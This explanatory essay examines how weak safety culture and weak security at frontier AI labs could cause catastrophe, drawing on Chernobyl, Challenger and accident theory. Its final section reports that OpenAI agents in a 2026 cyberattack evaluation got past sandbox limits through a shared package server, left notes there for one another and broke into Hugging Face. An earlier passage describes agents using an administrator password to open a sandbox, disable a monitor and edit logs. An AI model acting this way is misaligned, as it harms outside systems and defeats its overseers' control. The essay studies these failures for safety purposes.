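# Safety Culture and Security Failures at AI Labs as Causes of Catastrophic Accidents

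## What are safety culture and lab security, and how could their failure cause a catastrophe?

Safety culture is the shared values and habits that determine how much weight an organisation gives to safety when it conflicts with other goals, such as speed or cost. Lab security is the protection of an AI company's models, code and computers against theft, leaks and sabotage. Both matter most at frontier labs, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. A frontier lab could cause a catastrophe, meaning death or damage on a scale that a society cannot easily absorb, without anyone at the company intending it. An undetected engineering mistake or a badly protected server might be enough to start one.

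### From training to release

The AI models these companies build are very large mathematical functions. A training program runs for weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips, adjusting the numbers inside the function until it predicts text, code and images well. The lab then trains the model further on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. This later training gives the model skill at long tasks and its safeguards, such as a tendency to refuse requests for help with a biological weapon.

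Model weights are the numbers that training produces. They are stored in ordinary computer files, and anyone who has the files can run the model and, with a little further training, remove its safeguards. Labs also guard their algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make training cheaper or better. These are harder to secure than a file because they exist in code, documents and employees' memories.

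Before a lab releases a model, staff and outside specialists test it for dangerous abilities and try to get round its safeguards. Many of these tests involve agents, which are AI models that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a computer terminal. Testers usually run an agent in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate it from other systems. Labs also use new models within the company to write code or run experiments, often before or without public release. Outsiders see little of this use, which is called internal deployment. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025), drawing on earlier work by Stix and colleagues, warns that labs may keep their most advanced systems in internal use for long periods. Those systems could hold wide permissions and help to build their own successors while human oversight shrinks.

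Most frontier labs have published a safety framework, a policy on which capabilities count as dangerous and what the lab will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic issued an early one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. A lab's own staff usually judge whether a model has reached a dangerous capability and whether the response is adequate. The framework's value therefore depends on how they behave when following it would delay a product.

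### Chernobyl and the origin of the term

Nuclear engineers faced the same problem after the Chernobyl accident in Soviet Ukraine. On 26 April 1986, the staff of Unit 4 were running an electrical test to see whether a turbine could power essential equipment as it spun down, until the backup diesel generators started. The plan required a reactor output of at least 700 megawatts of heat. Output fell far below that, and the operators could raise it only to 200 megawatts. By then most of the control rods, which slow the chain reaction by absorbing neutrons, were out of the core. This type of reactor was unstable at such low power because steam bubbles in the cooling water sped up the reaction, which made more steam. The operators went ahead with the test. Soviet experts later calculated that power reached 100 times its normal level within four seconds. The explosions destroyed the reactor, 31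 plant workers and emergency responders died, and the authorities evacuated 135,000 people.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body for nuclear energy, asked its advisory group of safety experts, INSAG, to explain the Chernobyl accident. In the agency's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), the group blamed "a remarkable range of human errors and violations of operating rules" and said that features of the reactor had made them worse. It concluded that plants needed properly reviewed procedures and also a "nuclear safety culture".

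The group did not define the phrase until five years later, when the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) described it as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that safety issues, "as an overriding priority", get "the attention warranted by their significance". Safety culture in this sense has two components. Managers provide a framework of clear responsibilities, adequate resources and regular audits, and staff at every level respond to it with alertness and a questioning attitude. Following rules mechanically is not enough. The group expected every organisation to protest that it already did all this, so it added a list of observable signs and questions for self-examination. Later researchers have often relied on surveys of the safety climate, which are easier to collect and record what employees say about the priority of safety where they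 work.

INSAG revised its account of the accident in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), after new evidence showed that some of the operators' supposed violations had broken no rule. The plant's instructions, for instance, had not forbidden running the reactor below 700 megawatts. The evidence also exposed a fault in the emergency shutdown system. When fully withdrawn control rods began to drop, the graphite sections attached to them could briefly speed up the reaction in the lower core, so the attempt to shut the reactor down was probably a decisive factor in destroying it. Engineers had discovered the fault in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The chief design engineer told the other plants and promised changes but made none, apparently because people thought the dangerous conditions would never occur.

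INSAG still considered the operators' critical actions "most ill judged", but it now found a deficient safety culture among the designers and regulators as well as in the control room. This second account is more useful for thinking about AI labs because it focuses on the people who knew of a weakness for years and left it in place, rather than on the person who made the last mistake.

Security culture is a related idea. The IAEA guidance page *Safety and security culture* distinguishes safety work, which prevents accidents, from security work, which prevents intentional acts such as theft. Good habits in one do not guarantee good habits in the other. An engineer who asks what happens if a valve sticks may not consider who might want it to stick. People working on security also have to consider the insider threat, the risk that someone with legitimate access steals, leaks or sabotages.

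### Four routes to large-scale harm

**A mistake in training or configuration** could produce a model that is both capable and harmful. Someone changes a line of code or a setting, no test catches the error, and the training program efficiently optimises the model for the wrong objective. If later checks are also weak, the lab deploys the model.

OpenAI experienced a small and harmless version of the early steps in 2019. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe how they trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages of fiction in a positive and happy tone. Paid labellers picked the best of four continuations. From these choices the team built a reward model, a second network that gives a score r to each continuation y of a passage x. Training then pushed GPT-2 towards high values of

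R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here π is the probability the model in training assigns to the continuation, ρ is the probability the original model assigned to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The subtracted term keeps the model's output close to ordinary English.

While tidying the code, the team introduced a bug that reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty. Reversing the reward alone would usually have produced gibberish, but with both reversed, the model still wrote natural English while seeking the lowest score instead of the highest. The team had told labellers to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed only after it had finished. They suggested adopting a version of the Andon cord, which any worker in a Toyota factory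 can pull to stop the line. With such a mechanism, any labeller could have halted the run.

Nobody was harmed, and a model of that size could have done little damage anyway. The bug is instructive because it made the model good at the wrong task. Faulty software often crashes or works badly, which draws attention to the fault. This failure happened overnight, and the people who rated the model's output had no way to stop it.

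**Agents that act outside their limits.** Staff give an agent a hard task and broad access, because access makes it useful. The sandbox has a gap, or someone has switched off a monitor that slowed the work down. The agent finds that the gap helps with the task and exploits it. Many copies may be running at once, and they can reach other systems before a person has read the logs. These early steps have already happened. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. For a catastrophe to follow, the agents would also have to reach something whose failure harms many people, and their operators would have to fail to stop them in time. Kierans and colleagues describe such a case, in which a system with access to critical infrastructure causes widespread disruption before anyone can intervene effectively.

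A model's weights could be stolen or leaked if an attacker exploits an unpatched server or an employee copies files they don't need for their job. Whoever receives the weights can load them onto other computers and train away the model's safeguards. The model can then help them carry out cyberattacks or develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The harm depends on how capable the model is and on what else the user lacks, such as materials or laboratory skill.

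**A company could release a model whose dangers it missed or discounted.** Testers can miss a danger because they do not know what to look for. *Organizational Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives the example of KataGo, a program that played the board game Go far better than people did. Researchers then found a flaw that let human amateurs beat it consistently. In other cases, someone finds the danger and the company releases the model anyway.

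The same authors invented a story to show how this might happen. A company's chief risk officer warns that the next model could make hacking much easier, and the other executives reply that competitors do less about safety. After the release, an inexperienced hacker uses the model and nearly breaches a large bank. The company blocks the hacker's method and changes nothing else. When the officer objects to the next model, the chief executive points out that the harm predicted last time didn't happen. The officer resigns but can't speak out because of a non-disparagement agreement, and terrorists later use the new model to steal nuclear and biological secrets. The near miss at the bank should have alarmed the executives, but it made them more confident because it caused no serious harm.

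### "Organizational risks" as a source of catastrophe

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside wrote the story for a longer overview of catastrophic AI risks. A summary from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit in San Francisco, sorts the risks into four groups: malicious use, an AI race between companies or countries, rogue AIs that escape human control, and organisational risks. The separate group for organisational risks reflects the three researchers' argument that even a well-meaning lab without competitors could have a catastrophic accident.

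They cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, when the space race had largely faded, and the accident at Chernobyl, a state-run plant with no foreign competitor. They also cite an accident in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. They attribute that escape to a procedural failure and poor maintenance.

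The source of the Sverdlovsk outbreak is well established. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running south from the facility, in line with the wind shortly before the outbreak. Livestock had died farther along the same line. By the time the paper was published, President Boris Yeltsin had admitted that the facility was responsible, as PBS recounts. A map of victims cannot show why the spores got out, so the explanation that procedure and maintenance failed needs other evidence.

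The claim that these accidents happened without outside pressure also needs qualifying. INSAG's revised account of Chernobyl for the IAEA lists a regulator too weak to counter "pressures for production" among the causes. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside themselves describe a culture at NASA in which keeping up the pace of launches took priority over safety. The cases show that a disaster does not require a rival, but they are not examples of organisations failing without pressure, because an organisation's own targets can create it.

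The paper then compares AI with nuclear reactors. Reactors still have accidents, even though their physics is well understood and engineers test their components to extremes. Deep learning, the technique behind current AI models, has no comparable theory, its products are less reliable, and the industry's standards are looser. The paper concludes that labs should expect accidents and concentrate on keeping them from growing into catastrophes. This is a good argument about how often things will go wrong, but a weaker one about how bad the results will be. The damage an AI model can do depends on its abilities and on the systems it can reach, so we can't determine it from past accidents with reactors and spores.

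Their recommendations would change how a lab makes decisions. Before training a new model, a company would have to present positive evidence that its plans were safe, including a forecast of what the model would be able to do. It would hire outside red teams, which attack a system to find its faults, and widen access to a model in stages. A chief risk officer would review decisions to train or deploy, so that the chief executive did not make them alone, and an internal audit team would report directly to the board. The recommendations also include written plans for responding to incidents, a review of sensitive research before publication, security that may eventually have to match that of the best government agencies, and having at least 30 per cent of research scientists work on safety.

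Much of this list comes from finance, medicine and other hazardous industries, where such practices are common. The paper cites no trial of the full package at an AI lab, and it gives the 30 per cent as a rough figure without deriving it. The measures could fail through what the paper calls "safetywashing", in which a lab adopts the titles and vocabulary but few of its staff do work that reduces risk.

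### Why theft belongs with accidents

The CAIS summary classes model theft, along with accidental leaks, as an organisational risk rather than malicious use, even though theft is deliberate. One reason is that theft and accidents can result from the same neglect. If a lab lets hundreds of employees and agents copy the weights, a spy can steal them more easily and a malfunctioning agent can do more damage. If nobody reads the access logs, both will go unnoticed. Nuclear liability law reflects this connection. Kierans and colleagues point out that a plant operator remains liable for harm that third parties cause if the operator's security was inadequate. They argue that AI companies should likewise be held responsible for harm done with their systems, even when someone else misuses them.

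The other reason is that a developer cannot recall a stolen model. If a lab finds a fault in a model it runs on its own computers, it can cut off access and repair the model. It can do neither with a stolen copy, which works as well as the original, and it cannot see what the holder does with it. The anthrax spores at Sverdlovsk could not be recalled either, but they thinned out as the wind carried them, while a computer file can be copied repeatedly without degrading. Labs therefore have to prevent the theft. How strong their security must be depends on the attacker, so RAND, an American research institute, grades security on a scale that runs from stopping amateurs to stopping the most capable states.

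Safety and security can conflict even when a lab treats them together. The IAEA cautions that steps taken for one can affect the other. For example, safety improves when everyone who works with a system knows its weaknesses, but security often requires telling as few people as possible. A lab that hides a flaw from attackers may also hide it from its own engineers, who would then be working much like the operators at Chernobyl, unaware of what others had learned about their reactor three years earlier.

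## Why do complex organisations have accidents, and are AI labs prone to them?

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen noted in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) that accident reviews often name human error as a determining factor in 70 to 80 per cent of cases. He distrusted that figure because practically nobody follows written rules to the letter. Civil servants can disrupt an office without walking out simply by doing exactly what the rules require. An investigator who looks for a broken rule will therefore nearly always find one, even though the person blamed was often following established practice.

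Since the 1970s, researchers have tried to explain why organisations that know their work is dangerous still let small mistakes grow into disasters. They disagree about whether good management can prevent this. They developed their theories by studying reactors, ferries and spacecraft, whose operators differ in important ways from a company that trains AI models.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of why complex systems fail after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. *Normal Accidents* (1984, updated 1999) argues that a major accident becomes almost inevitable in a system that is both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that the parts can affect each other in ways the designers did not foresee, so operators may not understand what is happening. Tight coupling means that a failure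 in one part spreads to others before people can intervene.

When a system is both complex and tightly coupled, engineers can't predict how it will fail, and staff don't have time to work out what is happening when it does. Perrow called the result a normal accident because it follows from the system's design, even if it is rare. A complex system with some slack gives staff more time, while a simple, tightly coupled system may fail quickly but in ways engineers can predict and prepare for.

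In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), the engineer Nancy Leveson describes how operators can lose track of a plant's state. In several major accidents, including Three Mile Island, operators commanded a valve to move, and the control panel showed that it had. But the panel's signal depended on the valve's power supply, not its position. The valve had not moved, so the operators were managing the plant based on a false reading.

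Perrow argued that each new safeguard adds parts and connections, and so may create a new kind of accident. He pointed out that Chernobyl's operators were testing a safety system when the reactor exploded. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) recounts another of his examples, from the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

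Software can go wrong in the same way. NASA once tested an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control system, so that one could compensate for errors in the other. According to Leveson, the control software worked perfectly, and every software problem in the flight tests came from the additional code that managed the two versions.

Perrow concluded that societies should not build complex, tightly coupled systems if an accident would be extremely serious. Dulac and colleagues accept his account of the danger but find his conclusion too pessimistic, because the only remedy he considered was redundancy (backup parts and duplicate checks). Engineers can also replace a hazardous material with a safe one, simplify a design or cut the links between its parts. They can limit the harm from accidents without foreseeing every cause, as they do when they put lifeboats on a ship. These measures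 usually sacrifice some efficiency, since designers choose complexity and tight coupling so that a system can do more.

### Several safeguards with one weakness

Hazardous industries rely heavily on layers of defence, which the British psychologist James Reason compared to slices of Swiss cheese. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* explains that, in his model, the holes in the slices open and close at random, and harm occurs when they line up. Reason attributed the holes to two kinds of failure, according to *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents*. Active failures are errors or violations by front-line workers. Latent failures are poor management decisions and design flaws, which can go unnoticed or unrepaired for years, like the control-rod fault that engineers discovered at Ignalina in 1983.

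The value of the layers depends on whether they fail separately. Suppose that three safeguards stand between an AI agent and a system it must not reach: a sandbox, a program that monitors the agent's commands, and an engineer who reviews the logs. Each safeguard fails 1 time in 10. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

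Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause. The agent might find an administrator's password, for instance, with which it can open the sandbox, switch off the monitor and edit the logs. This shared cause defeats all three safeguards 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of the time. Each safeguard also fails for reasons of its own 0.09 of the time. The chance that all three fail is now about

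0.01 + 0.09³ = 0.0107, or 1 in 93.

The system is more than ten times as likely to fail as the first calculation suggested. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would reduce the chance of failure only to 1 in 99, while keeping three safeguards and halving the shared part of their failures would reduce it to 1 in 171. These numbers are invented, but in any set of safeguards with a common weakness, the shared cause accounts for nearly all of the remaining risk once there are a few safeguards.

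Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The political scientist Scott Sagan, writing about guards at nuclear sites, suggested two further ways extra protection can backfire. Guards may shirk because they assume a colleague is watching, and an organisation that feels well protected may take greater risks. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* used a computer simulation to add guards to a simple security system. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about common causes. Such a simulation can show that the mechanism is coherent, but not how often it operates in real organisations.

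### Drift towards the boundary

Rasmussen thought that weaknesses in an organisation's defences rarely coincide by chance. He cited court reports on several disasters, including Chernobyl and the 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. In his view, the organisations had moved steadily towards an accident as they tried to cut costs under competitive pressure.

He pictured daily work as movement inside a space with three boundaries: bankruptcy, unacceptable workload and the limit of safe operation. Managers try to avoid bankruptcy, workers look for ways to save effort, and everyone tries small variations on the usual routine. Together, these pressures and variations cause work to drift towards the limit of safe operation. Staff notice quickly when money is short or the work is exhausting, but in a system with several layers of defence, they may see no effect when one layer fails.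 The defences therefore tend to decay together while the plant appears to run normally.

His main example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987. The ferry was less stable because a shipyard had added heavy equipment, truck companies routinely loaded too much, and it carried excess passengers. Managers had also moved it to a different route and put crews under time pressure, which changed how the crews docked. Each group was trying to save money or time in its own area, and none could easily see that the safety of its decisions depended on what the others had done.

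Rasmussen concluded that if one trigger had been missing, another would very likely have set off the accident later. Leveson makes the same argument about Bhopal, where the company had shut down refrigeration, postponed maintenance and reduced the workforce before a worker left out a metal disk while washing pipes. A similar leak the year before, with less severe consequences, supports the view that the plant was already dangerous. But nobody can test whether the accident would have happened with the disk in place, and courts rarely report on companies that made the same cuts without having an accident, so Rasmussen's theory is better at explaining how an organisation reached an accident than at predicting which organisation will have the next one.

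Rasmussen's model also implies that if engineers widen the margin of safety, people may adapt by using up the extra room. Safety campaigns can counter the drift towards unsafe operation, but Rasmussen warned that the struggle for a good safety culture "will never end", because the pressure to save money and effort never stops. He preferred to make the limits of safe operation visible, so that people know when they are close to one and can practise recovering.

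### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The loss of the space shuttle Challenger shows how a drift towards accepting risk can look reasonable to the people inside an organisation. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's solid-fuel boosters against hot gas. The design did not allow for erosion of the rings, but the gas eroded them on some early flights. Engineers investigated and applied fixes, including a heat-resistant putty, and the shuttle kept returning safely. NASA came to treat the problem as an acceptable risk, as Columbia Magazine recounts in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

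The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance, meaning that people gradually accept departures from a safety standard because none has yet caused a disaster. In her 1996 book on the launch decision, she found that each round followed the same steps. Engineers saw a sign of danger, the agency formally acknowledged it, the engineers reviewed the evidence, the agency formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. Each round started from the risk accepted in the last one, so the standard moved a long way over the years without anyone deciding to abandon it.

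In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why experienced engineers missed the pattern. Some signals were mixed because a flight with damage was followed by one with little or none, so the latest fix seemed to have worked. Others were weak because an unusually bad result came from circumstances that people thought unlikely to recur. Eventually the damage became so routine that engineers took it as evidence that the shuttle was behaving as predicted. NASA grounded the shuttle for dangers it recognised as clear, such as a cracked fuel duct, but would not disrupt its schedule for an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to withstand.

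The shuttle's run of successful flights was much weaker evidence of safety than it looked. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found that managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it at 1 in 100. *Reflections on safety*, by a former spacecraft test engineer, compares both estimates with the final record of two shuttles lost in 135 missions, or 1 in 67.5. Before Challenger's last flight, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. The chance of such a run was about 79 per cent (0.99²⁴) if the engineers were right, and more than 99.9 per cent if the managers were. A perfect record was likely in either case, so it gave NASA almost no reason to believe the managers' estimate over the engineers'.

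On the night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, recommended a delay because the weather was unusually cold. NASA managers pushed back, and Thiokol's management approved the launch. The cold had stiffened the O-rings that sealed the booster joints. Hot gas escaped through one joint and ruptured the fuel tank, and all seven crew members died.

Vaughan found that everyone at NASA knew about the O-rings, so middle managers were not hiding the problem. But senior officials relied on the project engineers to say how serious it was. NASA held a formal, four-level review before each flight, at which anyone could raise objections. Each level worked from the analysis of the level below, so the review confirmed the original judgement instead of testing it. The internal safety office depended on NASA for its money and authority and couldn't run its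 own tests. Vaughan calls these conditions structural secrecy. People also took comfort from having followed every rule.

After the Challenger accident in 1986, the commission recommended an independent safety office with its own funding and direct authority over safety throughout NASA. The agency created the office but left each space centre with a separate safety organisation, funded by the activities it was supposed to oversee. In 2003, NASA lost the shuttle Columbia and its crew after a piece of insulating foam struck it. Foam had been coming off the fuel tank for years. Days after the accident, the programme manager said "We were comfortable with it" while holding up a piece of foam of about the same size.

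### Accidents as failures of control

Leveson's theory is meant for accidents in which nothing breaks. At a chemical plant in England, a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of cooling water. The software met its specification, but an accident still happened because the specification didn't require the water valve to always open before the catalyst valve. More reliable software would not have prevented the accident, because it would have followed the same specification.

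She therefore treats safety as a problem of control. A person or computer controlling a process needs a goal, a way to act on the process, a model of how it behaves and information about its current state. An accident happens when one of these is missing or wrong and a dangerous condition goes uncorrected. In the Challenger accident, the O-rings failed to hold back the gas, and NASA had also failed to act on what earlier flights revealed about them. The same analysis applies to engineers, the managers above them and regulators. Each level sets limits for the one below and needs accurate reports in return.

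According to Leveson, software makes systems harder to control because it removes physical limits on their complexity. A mechanical system can become only so complicated before it stops working, whereas programmers can easily write software whose behaviour nobody can predict under all conditions. Her theory is so broad that almost any accident counts as a failure of control once investigators know how it happened. This makes it less useful for estimating the chance of an accident than for finding a missing safeguard.

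### Can good organisations avoid accidents?

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Karl Weick and other American researchers looked for organisations that did dangerous work for long periods with very few serious accidents. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control, electricity grids and firefighting teams, and called them high-reliability organisations. They reported that leaders in these organisations prioritised both safety and performance, and that staff agreed on those goals. People learned from small incidents, backed up one another's work and could make decisions locally within a disciplined structure. Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later described the attitudes behind these habits, including constant concern with small failures and willingness to defer to whoever knows most about a problem, whatever their rank.

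Dulac and colleagues doubt that these findings answer Perrow. Roberts counted an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and had not, a test that nearly any hazardous organisation still operating would pass. More importantly, the organisations studied lacked the properties that worried Perrow. Air traffic control is safe partly because its designers divided the sky into separate sectors and kept aircraft far apart, which gives controllers time to correct a mistake. La Porte and a colleague themselves wrote that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". The space shuttle, by contrast, had more than 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, and it flew with over 3,000 waivers for problems that NASA had not fully resolved.

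The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which protects submarine hulls against flooding, is better evidence for the optimists. The Navy created it after losing the USS Thresher in 1963, and according to *Reflections on safety* no submarine certified under the programme has since been lost. The USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968, was not certified. However, the programme deals with one well-defined physical hazard, so it is a good model for enforcing known precautions but a less obvious one for discovering unknown dangers.

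Sagan tested both theories on US nuclear weapons in his book *The Limits of Safety*. This was a hard case for Perrow's side, because few organisations have had stronger reasons to avoid accidents or more disciplined staff. Sagan summarises the findings in *More Will Be Worse*, a chapter on the spread of nuclear weapons. Several of the incidents he uncovered took place during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962:

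- At Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, the Strategic Air Command put nuclear warheads on nine of ten test missiles. It then launched the tenth on a test that it had scheduled before the crisis. Nobody had considered that the Soviet Union might know about the warheads and mistake the test for an attack.
- At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, officers rigged their missiles so that they could launch them without outside authorisation. Someone later altered the evidence to keep higher authorities from finding out.
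- On 28 October, the air defence command received a report that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. A radar operator had loaded a test tape that simulated an attack. Officers discovered the error only after the expected explosion did not happen.

The military left the relevant procedures unchanged after each incident, and its commanders repeated many of the same operations during a nuclear alert in October 1973. Sagan explains this lack of learning by adding politics to Perrow's theory. Leaders have an incentive to blame operators, since dismissing someone is easier than changing a procedure. Operators know this, so they keep quiet about incidents. A strong shared culture can make matters worse if its members care most about the organisation's reputation and disregard critics.

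One of his examples also shows how extra safeguards can be dangerous. The United States had a radar station at Thule, Greenland, to warn of a Soviet attack, and installed sensors there to detect an explosion in case the radar went silent. The Strategic Air Command wanted its own confirmation, so it kept a nuclear-armed B-52 bomber circling overhead. If the bomber had crashed and its weapons had exploded, the accident would have looked like the attack it was there to confirm.

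A defender of high-reliability theory could argue that the system contained its errors, since no accidental nuclear war took place, but the Tampa case counts against this. No safeguard caught the mistake in time, and the officers learned the truth because the city was still standing. In the closing pages of *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan credited the military with performing "with more success than we should have reasonably expected". His evidence shows that dangerous errors survive in a disciplined organisation more clearly than it shows how often they would lead to disaster.

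### Do AI labs fit the theories?

Matthijs Maas, and separately Robert Williams and Roman Yampolskiy, have applied normal accident theory to AI. Leveson's requirements for control are useful for checking how well the theory fits. Staff at a frontier lab have goals for a model and can usually stop it. They are much less able to predict its behaviour, and when it acts quickly they may not know what it is doing.

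AI models are hard to predict because of the way they are made. Engineers can inspect every number in a model's weights and still not know how it will respond to an unfamiliar task. *Organizational Risks* contrasts the physics of reactors with deep learning, which has no mature theory. This lack of theory makes unforeseen interactions more likely. Leveson describes a similar period in the early nineteenth century, when high-pressure steam engines spread through industry and frequently exploded. Engineers were learning how to build better engines, but their safety devices did little good until they understood how pressure and corrosion destroyed boilers.

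Interactions between a model and its surroundings add to the complexity. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that the risk comes from digital systems, computing hardware and a company's decision-making acting together, so testing a model alone is not enough. If a lab's training jobs, tests and internal agents share computers or passwords, a fault in one can reach the others. If the lab uses copies of the same model as the agent, the monitor and the reviewer, a blind spot in that model can make all three fail, as in the safeguard calculation.

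Agents can also make a lab more tightly coupled, because many copies can act before anyone reads the logs. In the Hugging Face break-in, the effects reached another company's computers.

AI labs also change faster than the organisations that high-reliability researchers admired. Dulac and colleagues count only a few major changes in nearly 75 years of aircraft carrier operations. Brundage and colleagues write that the findings of an audit at an AI company may become misleading within days or weeks because the model, the software around it or its users' behaviour has changed. A lab's staff may have to relearn how their system fails after every new model, without the years of practice that a carrier crew can get on the same flight deck.

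There are also good reasons to think the comparison with reactors goes too far. A lab can pause a training run, return to an earlier saved copy or withdraw a faulty update, and engineers can switch off the servers without risking a meltdown. Much of the work is therefore complex without being tightly coupled, and staff have time to think if managers let them use it. Labs can create more slack by limiting what agents may do, giving each one separate passwords and widening access in stages. Dulac and colleagues thought Perrow had overlooked measures of this kind.

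Serious harm usually also requires steps outside the lab. Someone has to act on a model's bad advice, and a criminal with a capable model may still lack materials or skill. Banks, hospitals and power companies have their own safeguards. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, expect ordinary safety practices to be enough to manage the risks.

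How reassuring this is depends on what the lab is doing. Engineers can often repair a model on the lab's own computers, but they cannot recall a stolen copy, and an agent with wide access to other systems may do damage that no software update can reverse. Outside safeguards help less if many organisations depend on the same model and it fails in all of them at once. Perrow offered no way to convert complexity and coupling into an accident rate, so we cannot use the theories to estimate how likely a catastrophe is. Judged by complexity and coupling, though, agents with broad permissions are the part of a lab's work most like the systems he feared.

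Vaughan's findings may apply more widely than Perrow's, because they do not require tight coupling. AI models often behave in ways their developers did not expect, just as every shuttle flight produced anomalies. Staff who repeatedly see odd behaviour in tests, without any harm resulting, have the same reasons as NASA's engineers to regard it as normal. A written safety framework might not prevent this, since NASA's staff followed their procedures too.

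### Why safety culture may not transfer

David Manheim, who studies risks from AI, argues in a preprint that labs need a safety culture but will find it hard to borrow one from other industries, because such a culture usually requires agreement about the risks. Pilots and airline managers both know what a crash is, but AI researchers disagree about which dangers are real. Colleagues at the same lab may therefore see a precaution as essential or as a waste of time.

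People also pay more attention to dangers they meet regularly or that could hurt them. A submarine's crew, for example, dives in the vessel they maintain. Most of the serious risks from AI are rare or lie in the future, and mostly threaten people other than the developers. Checklists and drills reinforce good habits in other fields because they deal with hazards that staff face now. Manheim doubts that such routines can address many AI risks directly.

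NASA's experience suggests that personal exposure to the danger is not enough either. After Challenger, the agency brought astronauts into management and gave them a part in the final launch decision, partly to make everyone more aware of the danger. Astronauts had more at stake than anyone, but they relied on the same engineering judgements as their colleagues, and the agency still came to accept foam strikes like the one that destroyed Columbia.

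AI labs also have their own habits, which Manheim traces to universities and technology start-ups. Few academic researchers have had to consider whether their work could cause a disaster, and start-ups reward people for moving quickly. Executives who want to change these habits need to hire people who care about safety, because a company's culture depends on its staff as well as its leaders. *Organizational Risks* recommends that developers borrow the high-reliability practice of preparing for surprises, which they can do without first agreeing on what will go wrong.

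Manheim suggests using risk analysis to look for future dangers, having people attack systems to find faults, and inviting outside audits. He expects audits to be most useful at companies that already prioritise safety. He warns that most safety measures turn into box-ticking where people don't care about safety, and cites the car makers that cheated on their emissions tests.

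## What went wrong when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face?

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to do this, and nobody there realised what they had done until 20 July. Yet staff had seen an agent get past its internet restrictions in late May. In June they investigated an alert and let the test continue. In July they repaired a server that agents had taken over and restarted the tests.

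Most of what outsiders know about those decisions comes from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August and a shorter post published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company gives times to the minute for the agents' actions but reveals much less about what its employees thought or who was in charge.

### An isolated test with a shared server

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can attack software. Each task gives an agent a program with a specified flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. Two models took part in the break-in. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. The other, which did most of the damage, was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate.

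OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. The agents still needed to install software, so the sandboxes could reach Artifactory, a server inside OpenAI that stored software packages and downloaded new ones from the internet. Many sandboxes used the same password for it.

### Signs in May and June

Agents left their first file on the package server on 20 April, and more followed during training in May. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using Google Drive documents that it could not open. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. The agent tried and failed to reach the internet through the package server, and wrote a file there in the process. Four days later, an agent that lacked a file left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message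 board.

On 13 May another agent looked for the same file on Hugging Face, using a user's access key that was already exposed on the internet. OpenAI disclosed this in August. In September the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found evidence that on 13 May agents had also taken over two Hugging Face accounts and sent the company's servers oddly formatted files, apparently to look for weaknesses. He told Reuters that catching this in May could have prevented the July attack (*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses*, Claims Journal, 2026). Researchers found no sign that the probing succeeded, and neither they nor OpenAI found a link to the July break-in.

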